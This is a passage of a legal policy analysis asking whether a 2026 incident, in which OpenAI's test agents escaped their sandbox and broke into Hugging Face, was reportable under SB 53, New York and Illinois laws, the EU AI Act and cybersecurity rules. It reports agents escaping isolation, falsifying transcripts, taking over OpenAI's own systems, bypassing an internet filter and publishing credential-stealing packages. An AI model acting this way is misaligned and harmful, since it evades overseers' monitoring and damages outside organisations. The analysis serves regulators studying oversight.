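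SB 53's exemption for evaluations also applies only to deception. If a model under test caused a death through loss of control, the developer would have to report it whatever the test was for. Some press accounts suggest a broader exemption. Mission Local, for example, describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation" and lists physical injury and death among its examples.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This condition is the hardest to meet. SB 53 does not define "materially increased" or give a baseline. The increase could be relative to what the developer believed before the incident, to older models, or to a world without the model. The choice of baseline matters because an incident can reveal that a model was already dangerous without making it more dangerous.

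The argument that the break-in met this condition starts from what the agents did. They coordinated an attack on a real company, Hugging Face, and gained administrator-level control inside it within a day. Agents that can do this might be able to do the same to a hospital or a power company. Arnold and Llerena doubt that this is enough. They point out that almost every improvement in a model increases what it could do in the wrong circumstances, and that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

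The wording also requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, so evidence that the agents were skilled hackers is not enough. If falsified transcripts had kept OpenAI's responders from noticing the attack, the link would be strong, because a model that can hide a cyberattack from its developer's monitoring could hide a worse one. But OpenAI's own timeline suggests that staff were slow to notice the attack because they did not connect several warning signs they saw in May, June and early July. Nobody has shown that false records caused them to miss it.

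The break-in probably does not qualify, though the case is closer than it looked in July. The agents appear to have falsified records, and the exemption for evaluations probably does not apply. But it is uncertain whether they falsified the records to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, and there is little evidence that their deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could change this conclusion.

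Arnold and Llerena object to writing a trigger this way. Often nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception, or pointed to greater danger, until someone has investigated it. A reporting duty is supposed to start that investigation, but this one begins only after the company has answered the questions an investigator would ask. The company also has an obvious interest in answering them in a way that avoids a report.

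Under these conditions, OpenAI would have a good argument for not reporting the September 20 incident, in which an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The exemption for evaluations could not apply, because the agent was in training. But getting past a filter may or may not involve deception, and asking a chatbot questions is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Mission Local says that SB 53 did not cover the breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's systems or the hijacking of a German website in May. That is clearly right for the three items that require harm, since nobody has reported an injury or a billion-dollar loss from any of these incidents. For deception, it is only a presumption, because little is known about what those agents recorded or concealed.

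### The emergency office's position and who has the final word

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. In the remark Mission Local quotes, he did not say which condition was missing. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

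Snow's conclusion is defensible, but he gave it 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their August reports, when the public did not yet know about the falsified transcripts. Mission Local published the spokesperson's statement on September 9, after those reports, and it shows no sign that the office had changed its view. The spokesperson was also responding to a claim that few people are making. Someone can accept that most cybersecurity incidents at AI companies should stay off the list and still think that a developer should report an attack by its own escaped agents.

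KQED reached the same conclusion, but its reasoning is less convincing. It described the duty as limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception item, but then relied on an exemption that appears only in that item. Arnold and Llerena called the answer "far from clear", though their view is closer to Snow's than this suggests. They agree that the three harm-based items do not apply, and they consider the risk condition, the most likely basis for Snow's conclusion, the hardest to satisfy.

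Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, and a court, not the emergency office, would then decide what the definition means. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, can be penalized. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

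A company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies can still file a report. For the Hugging Face break-in, the 15-day filing period would have ended on August 4 if counted from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Reports are short, exempt from California's public records law, and can be amended later. But a report must explain why the incident qualifies. A company filing under the deception item would have to tell the state that its model had deceived it in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state may pass that statement on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Few company lawyers would volunteer such a statement when the law probably didn't require a report.

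At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether any company was complying. If almost nothing qualifies, an absence of reports could mean that companies are obeying the law or ignoring it, and the state has little way to tell which.

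### What else SB 53 gives the state

None of SB 53's provisions beyond incident reporting would have told the state about the break-in, although several cover the conditions in which it happened. A defender of the law could argue that these provisions should have warned the state about escaping agents. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not finished.

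The closest duty requires a large frontier developer to send the emergency office a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule. Running an unreleased model in the company's own test environment is arguably internal use, so this duty would cover models that the public never sees.

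However, a risk assessment estimates what might happen, so a company can write one without listing incidents, dates or victims. SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty depends on an assessment with no required content, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. Even an honest summary can include only what its writers know. The OpenAI leaders who handled the takeover of the package service on July 5 did not know that agents were using a message board, so a summary based on what they knew would have missed one of the most important warnings.

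Each large developer must also publish a safety framework, including how it manages the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use. The attorney general can sue a company that does not follow its own framework. If a victim, a journalist or some other source told the state about an escape, such a suit could lead to a penalty for poor containment. The company must also publish a report on each new model, but only when it makes the model available to others, so the research model that did most of the hacking would not have needed one.

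Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for both the public and developers. In principle, Hugging Face could have used it in July. But the office is only required to review reports from developers, and may choose whether to review the others. A victim would also struggle to explain why an event qualified, because it cannot see whether the agent deceived its developer. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it did not know whose model was responsible.

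Employees have somewhat more room to speak. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. An OpenAI employee who saw agents reaching the internet in May could in theory have used this protection, but would have had to conclude from a few odd events that mass casualties were a real possibility, and then go outside the company alone.

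From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. The report will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed under the statutory definition, which on Snow's reading excludes the Hugging Face break-in. A report with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that frontier models had behaved well or that their escapes had hurt nobody.

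Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the state might not have learned much. A report needs only the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The office must review what it receives, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand logs or question staff. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report could leave out, including how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the attack, and whether OpenAI should have recognized the risk from earlier incidents.

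The emergency office cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident by itself, because its power to write regulations extends only to accepting equivalent federal rules. The law's annual review doesn't cover that definition either. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies and models the law covers. When Mission Local asked about the law's limits, a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the legislature would have to amend the law to cover events like the Hugging Face break-in.

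### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. She signed on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment brought the law close to California's, and IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that it became law in March 2026. Summaries written before then may be out of date, because the original bill defined reportable incidents differently. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, describe the remaining differences between the two laws as minor but meaningful.

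Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives July 7. Illinois thus adopted California's definition less than a week before agents entered Hugging Face. Dunne (2026), in a commentary for George Washington University, sees the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds independent audits.

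Arnold and Llerena point out that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. If the same break-in happened again after the New York and Illinois laws took effect, it would not meet any of the three harm-based items in either state, and there would be the same doubts about whether it met the deception item. The laws differ on how fast a company must report, to whom, and when the requirement takes effect.

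| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 2026 | July 6 or 7, 2026 |
| Reporting duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 or January 1, 2028; sources differ |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | State oversight office | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

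New York's starting date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), and its 72-hour deadline from Hochul's announcement of the law. The sources give different dates for Illinois. Morrison Foerster and LegiScan both give January 1, 2027 as the act's effective date, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for several duties, including incident reporting. Both could be right if the act takes effect a year before some of its duties begin. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, can confirm when reporting begins, and a developer that has not checked it should prepare for the earlier date.

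The shorter deadlines would matter for an incident that clearly met the definition. Illinois also requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. But the shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July, because a 72-hour deadline counted from July 20 would have ended on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public about its role.

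The three laws share wording and therefore gaps, which other states may copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus. That consensus is mainly about requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and less about which incidents they should report. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

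None of the three states appears to have changed the definition since the break-in. In August, OpenAI itself called for an amendment to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On November 10, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

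## Checking an incident against the EU AI Act

OpenAI had told the European Commission about the Hugging Face break-in by July 23, 2026, three days after it linked its agents to the attack. California's law probably didn't require a report of the break-in, and the EU AI Act may not have either. The Act's definition of a serious incident may leave out cyberattacks, and the Act may not apply to the research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

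### Two duties and one definition

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October 2026 commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch explain that a model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is a particular set-up that puts a model to use. The reporting duties for models and systems are separate, but both depend on the same definition of a "serious incident".

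Article 55 binds providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one, a threshold one-tenth of California's. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

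This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers until August 2, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duty was therefore in force when agents entered Hugging Face in July, but the Commission could not yet impose fines for breaching it.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use for hiring or credit scoring. It does not cover an in-house hacking test. The EU also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems this summer, so they will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

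Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption";
- someone breaches obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- there is "serious harm to property or the environment".

All four describe harm that has already happened, and Sidhu and colleagues read the definition as leaving out near misses.

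### What the Code of Practice adds

Much of the practical detail is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". It adds a category that Article 3(49) lacks, serious cybersecurity breaches, and sets a deadline for each kind of incident, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

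| What happened | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (signatories) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

After the first report, a signatory must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California requires a short description, while the Code requires the chain of events, the harm, the victims, and a root cause analysis that includes any safeguards that failed or that the model bypassed.

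Signatories to the Code must also look beyond their own logs for incidents by reviewing media reports, social media posts and incident databases. Hugging Face's announcement that an AI agent had attacked it is the kind of report this measure is meant to find.

The Code covers near misses separately, in its rules on Model Reports. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have "materially undermined" this justification, and the Code's examples of such events include near misses "involving the model or a similar model". The signatory must send the AI Office the new version within five business days of a confirmed update.

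A near miss can therefore reach the regulator, but more slowly than a serious incident and only if the company accepts that the near miss weakens the case for the model's safety. Because of the words "similar model", a developer whose unreleased research model escapes may have to revise the Model Report for a product that resembles it.

### Was the break-in a serious incident?

The break-in did not kill or injure anyone. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, at least for now, and LawAI finds no public evidence of a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. A breach involving a lot of personal data might qualify, but the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests.

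**Harm to property.** The only harm left to consider is the damage to Hugging Face's systems. LawAI says "property" appears to mean physical objects, at least where the Act deals with AI systems. The agents broke no hardware, so on this reading the break-in was not a serious incident under Article 3(49).

The Act's text does not settle whether stolen source code and compromised servers count as harm to property. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague. A lawyer could argue that they do count, since California expressly includes intangible property and the OECD, whose list of harms is very similar to the Act's, treats financial losses to organisations as harm to property. But the harm would also have to be "serious", and Hugging Face has not published the cost of the clean-up. A company whose incident might qualify only under this item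 would have a reasonable argument for not reporting it.

**A serious cybersecurity breach.** The Commission has tried to fill this gap in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which LawAI quotes. They extend serious incidents to include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a person or the model itself copies the model's weights out of a secure environment.

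"Related to the model" could mean only attacks *on* a model. LawAI replies that a model that exfiltrates itself is the attacker, so the guidelines must also cover attacks *by* models. This only partly answers the objection, because a model that exfiltrates itself steals its developer's property, whereas Hugging Face was an outsider.

The Code supports LawAI's conclusion better than the guidelines do. A signatory must report if its model's involvement "(directly or indirectly) led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, and this wording does not limit the breach to the developer's own systems. The Code also lists cyber offences by models among the risks signatories must manage.

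Neither document makes clear what "serious" means here. LawAI points to the number of agents, their escape from isolation and the transcripts they falsified. The damage to the victim seems at least as relevant. The agents gained administrator-level control of live systems and took private code and credentials, which seems serious enough to qualify.

Two breaches of OpenAI's own network fit the guidelines' wording at least as well. Agents took over its package service in June and a research cluster on July 19, both of which are arguably part of the models' "physical infrastructure". OpenAI discovered the first takeover on July 5. If that takeover was reportable, the Code's five-day deadline ended on July 10, the day before agents entered Hugging Face. A report would have given the AI Office a reason to ask why OpenAI had already restarted its cyber tests. However, the Act may not cover a model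 that is not yet on the market, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, until July 9.

### Does the Act cover unreleased models?

The Act generally applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that this exemption covers pre-market testing and that Article 55's reporting duty relates to market access. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official disagrees and told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model's escape from its test environment affects the EU market.

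The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but that exception appears to be about tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI had not meant to test anything on Hugging Face, so the exception probably does not help the Commission, even though Hugging Face is a real company.

Some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this happens when a provider builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. A company that used a powerful unreleased model every day to write its software might therefore have to file reports about it. The argument is weaker for a test, because testing a model does not obviously count as putting a system into service. The Act's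 definition of putting into service also refers to use in the EU, so a company that used the model only in California could argue that the rule did not apply.

LawAI makes a simpler argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents took part in the incident. OpenAI released Sol two days before agents entered Hugging Face. If Sol's involvement brings the incident under the Act, the "relevant information" that OpenAI must report includes what the research model did, because that model was the main attacker and a report that left it out would be useless.

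This works only if Sol's agents contributed to the breach and were not just present in the same test. But both the Act and the Code accept an indirect contribution, which is not hard to show when hundreds of agents were sharing information on one message board.

LawAI also mentions the view that the Act already binds a company while it is building a model it plans to sell in the EU, although the Commission cannot enforce the rules until the company releases the model. This would make the release date almost irrelevant to whether the Act applies. Article 55 offers some support for this view. It requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But this view would not cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. If that model had attacked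 Hugging Face without Sol, OpenAI could have made a good case that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

Whether the models were being evaluated matters less under the AI Act than under California law. LawAI points out that the Act requires adversarial testing of these models, and sees no reason to excuse an incident because OpenAI had lowered the safeguards for a test.

### Does a signatory owe more?

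Article 55 imposes the same duty on every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code. Signing is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways. But signatories have made more specific promises about what they will report and when.

These promises matter most in a borderline case like this one. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that "property" means physical objects, that the Commission's guidelines do not bind it, and that "without undue delay" sets no deadline in days. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so it has accepted that serious cybersecurity breaches count and that it has five days to report one.

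However, the Code does not bind the courts. A signatory that reports on the sixth day has broken its commitment under the Code, but the Commission would still have to show that it broke Article 55. According to LawAI, the Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that signatories can expect "increased trust" in return. A non-signatory is freer to choose its own procedure but has to convince the AI Office that the procedure is good enough.

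### What OpenAI reported and what it had to report

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed on July 23 that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. He declined to give details. If the Code's five days ran from July 20, OpenAI met the July 25 deadline.

OpenAI probably had to report the incident under the AI Act, because it had signed the Code and one of the models involved was on sale by the time agents entered Hugging Face. A court might disagree, since the argument depends on non-binding documents and a broad reading of "serious incident". The Act's reporting duty did not require OpenAI to tell the public on July 21, publish a technical report in August or let METR's team read its transcripts.

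LawAI's full title says the Act mandates incident reporting "If We're Lucky". LawAI worries that the next incident may involve only unreleased models, or a company that interprets the reporting duty more narrowly. Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents give some idea of how companies behave when the duty is unclear.

- **The German website.** The site that agents hijacked in May was DseWiki, a collaborative site for developers. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) describes research that counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, which used the site as a message board until July 2. OpenAI reported this incident to the Commission. Regnier would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which found no theft or measurable harm and no deadline that obviously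 applied.
- **RubyGems.** Also in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* in September.

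The RubyGems incident looks more like a cybersecurity breach than the DseWiki incident does, yet of the two, OpenAI reported only DseWiki. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. OpenAI may also have thought the RubyGems incident wasn't serious, or it may have reported DseWiki because journalists were already asking about it. The public record doesn't show which reasons applied, and one company's reports are a poor guide to what the law requires. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

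"Lucky" is a fair description for unreleased models, because coverage in July depended on Sol's involvement and release date. It is less fair for cyberattacks, because the Code names serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI had signed the Code. The main problem there is that nobody has defined "serious".

### Guidance and enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has published little to help with that definition. Its draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems under Article 73, not Article 55, as the law firm Freshfields points out. For general-purpose models, a company can consult the paragraph in the guidelines, the Code and a reporting template from November 2025. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI wants the AI Office to amend the guidelines to confirm that attacks by models count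 and to say whether near misses do.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Infobae reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that it can do so for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules.

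In early November the Commission followed up with specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, including how many there were and which took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Companies cannot report escapes they have not noticed, even under a clearer definition.

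On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. Such a case could go ahead even if neither company had missed a reporting deadline. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

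## Checking an incident against cybersecurity and data-breach laws

Companies had to report computer break-ins long before AI agents could commit them, and these reporting laws do not require anyone to be hurt. On severity alone, the Hugging Face break-in would meet the requirements of several of these laws far more easily than it meets California's definition of a critical safety incident. A legislator could therefore object that an AI law does not need to cover incidents that cybersecurity law already covers.

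The objection fails mainly because cybersecurity laws put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data the intruder reached. The main ones in the United States are the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rule for listed companies, and the states' data-breach laws. The EU has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and NIS2, a cybersecurity directive. On an ordinary reading, none of them would have required OpenAI to report that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face may have had to report very little.

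| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Did Hugging Face have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed terms) | Organisations in critical infrastructure sectors | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief that it happened | No, not in force; probably yes under the proposal |
| SEC rule | Listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days from deciding that it is material | No, not listed |
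| State breach laws | Holders of personal data | Unauthorised acquisition of listed kinds of personal data | Varies; 30 days in California | Probably not |
| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | Only if the agents reached personal data |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Possibly, if the directive covers it |

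### The US rule for critical infrastructure

CIRCIA would bind about 316,000 American organisations across 16 sectors, according to the government estimate cited in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* places the duty to report on a covered entity that "experiences" an incident. The duty takes effect only through a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that would receive the reports.

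That rule is more than a year late. CISA published the proposed version, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), in April 2024, and the act gave the agency 18 months from then to issue the final rule. That deadline passed in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face break-in. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still under review on November 11, and its terms and effective date were unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

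National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. It describes the proposed terms as if they were settled, but they could still change. Many commenters asked for clearer definitions and lighter duties, and CISA said it was considering their comments. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* warns that the description of who must report may also change.

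CIRCIA therefore did not require anyone to report any 2026 incident up to that point, though private companies could report to CISA voluntarily. Federal civilian agencies have to report under separate requirements, so if escaped AI agents had broken into one agency's systems, that agency would have had to report it.

CISA's proposed rule is still the best available guide to whether the next break-in would have to be reported. It would probably cover Hugging Face. The rule would apply to organisations in critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, if they are larger than a small business or meet a sector-specific test. One such test covers any organisation that maintains software with direct access to computing resources, or software that directly depends on such software. Hugging Face maintains widely used programming libraries, so it could meet this test whatever its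 size.

The break-in would also count as a "substantial cyber incident". A substantial loss of confidentiality is enough, and the agents copied private source code and gained administrator-level control of live systems. The definition does not require a human attacker or a malicious motive. It excludes good-faith hacking done at the specific request of a system's owner, but that exclusion would not apply here because OpenAI ordered the test and Hugging Face owned the systems.

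Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If it first had good reason on Monday to believe an intrusion had occurred, the 72-hour reporting period would have ended on Thursday, the day it published its notice.

A defender of the proposed rule could point out that OpenAI was also a victim, because its agents broke into its own systems. They took over its package service in June and a research cluster on July 19. OpenAI is very likely large enough for the rule to cover it. It discovered the first takeover on July 5. If that was a covered incident, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

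This is the best case for relying on cybersecurity law, but it has two weaknesses. The incident must jeopardise a system "without lawful authority", and OpenAI could argue that its own agents were running on its own machines with its permission. That argument is not very convincing, since OpenAI had not permitted them to take administrator control. OpenAI could also argue that an internal outage was not substantial.

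The other weakness is that the report would have been about OpenAI's network. It would have had to include a timeline of the compromised system's communications with other systems, which might have revealed that agents had reached the internet. But CISA would have received it as a report of a hacked server, and the proposal would not have required OpenAI to explain that it had lost control of a model under test.

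### Investors and personal data

The SEC's rule exists to inform investors. A listed company must decide without unreasonable delay whether a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to disclose it. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI was listed in July.

Meta is publicly listed, and its systems also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. But the SEC's definition covers only incidents that jeopardise the company's own systems or the information on them, so an attack from Meta's systems that endangered only somebody else's would not qualify. Even if it did, a break-in that crippled a small firm could easily be immaterial to investors in a company as big as Meta. Mondaq notes that defence contractors must separately report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that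 duty also concerns their own systems and work.

Every American state has a data-breach law. These laws generally require an organisation to notify people if an intruder acquires certain kinds of data it holds about them, such as social security numbers, medical records or account passwords. Many also require notice to the state's attorney general. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days.

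The agents took source code, service credentials and datasets that seem to relate to hacking tests. These are valuable, but they are mostly not on the states' lists of data that require a notice. The agents also read technical records of search queries, which might include personal details, but nothing public suggests that they included the listed kinds of data. Someone deciding whether a similar break-in is reportable should start with an inventory of the files the agents opened, because these laws depend much more on the kind of data exposed than on the depth of the intrusion.

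### The European rules

The GDPR defines personal data much more broadly than the American state laws do, and a name or an email address can be enough. An intrusion this deep may well have exposed personal data about staff or users. If it did, Hugging Face had 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version applies.

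Hugging Face reported a 2024 breach to data protection authorities and law enforcement, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. In July 2026, the company announced that it had reported a later breach to law enforcement and said it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data. It is not publicly known whether the company also notified a data protection authority about the later breach.

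A lawyer might argue that OpenAI owed its own GDPR notice. Its agents copied private data out of Hugging Face and put some of it in public datasets, so if any of that data was personal, OpenAI arguably became responsible for it. The argument is untested, and the notice would describe the exposed data but would not have to explain how the agents escaped.

NIS2 is more useful for catching precursors. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused, or "is capable of causing", severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. A company may have to report before the worst harm happens, which California's three harm-based items do not require. NIS2 also defines near misses as events that could have compromised a system but did not, and lets organisations report them voluntarily.

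For cloud providers and some other digital services, a 2024 Commission regulation adds more specific triggers, including the theft of trade secrets. Private source code is usually a trade secret. If Hugging Face counts as a cloud provider under NIS2, the break-in was very likely reportable, with a first warning due within 24 hours. But its status under the directive is unclear, and member states apply NIS2 through their own laws. Either way, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack under NIS2, because companies must report only incidents that affect their own services.

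### Why the duty falls on the victim

Legislators had good reason to put the reporting duty on victims, since ordinary hackers hide and won't report themselves whatever the law says. But when the intruder is an AI agent under test, the responsible party is a known company with lawyers and detailed logs, so it can be expected to comply too.

Hugging Face's first account of its breach shows that a victim may not know which AI model was behind an attack. The company did work out how the intruder got in. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited a flaw in the systems that process uploads. But the company could only suggest that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open one with no restrictions.

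A developer was testing its own models after deliberately switching off their filters, and one of the models had never been released outside the company. Both of Hugging Face's guesses imply instead that an outsider was misusing a model. Even if Hugging Face had reported them honestly and on time, an official reading the report would probably have looked for a criminal and had little reason to ask AI developers to check their own tests.

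More detailed forms would only partly solve this. CISA's proposal lists what a report must contain, including the affected systems, the flaws exploited, the victim's defences, the intruder's techniques and any identifying information about those responsible. It has no item for whether an AI acted, which model it was, what instructions it had or why it attacked. Once Hugging Face knew that the agents were OpenAI's, it would probably have had to update its report to name the company, but it could not have explained the agents' behaviour.

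CISA could add questions about AI without waiting for Congress, because the proposal also requires any other information the agency requests on its web form. The agency updated its existing voluntary form on November 9. MeriTalk describes new questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, but mentions none about AI agents. Adding one would be easy and worthwhile, though many victims would have to answer that they did not know.

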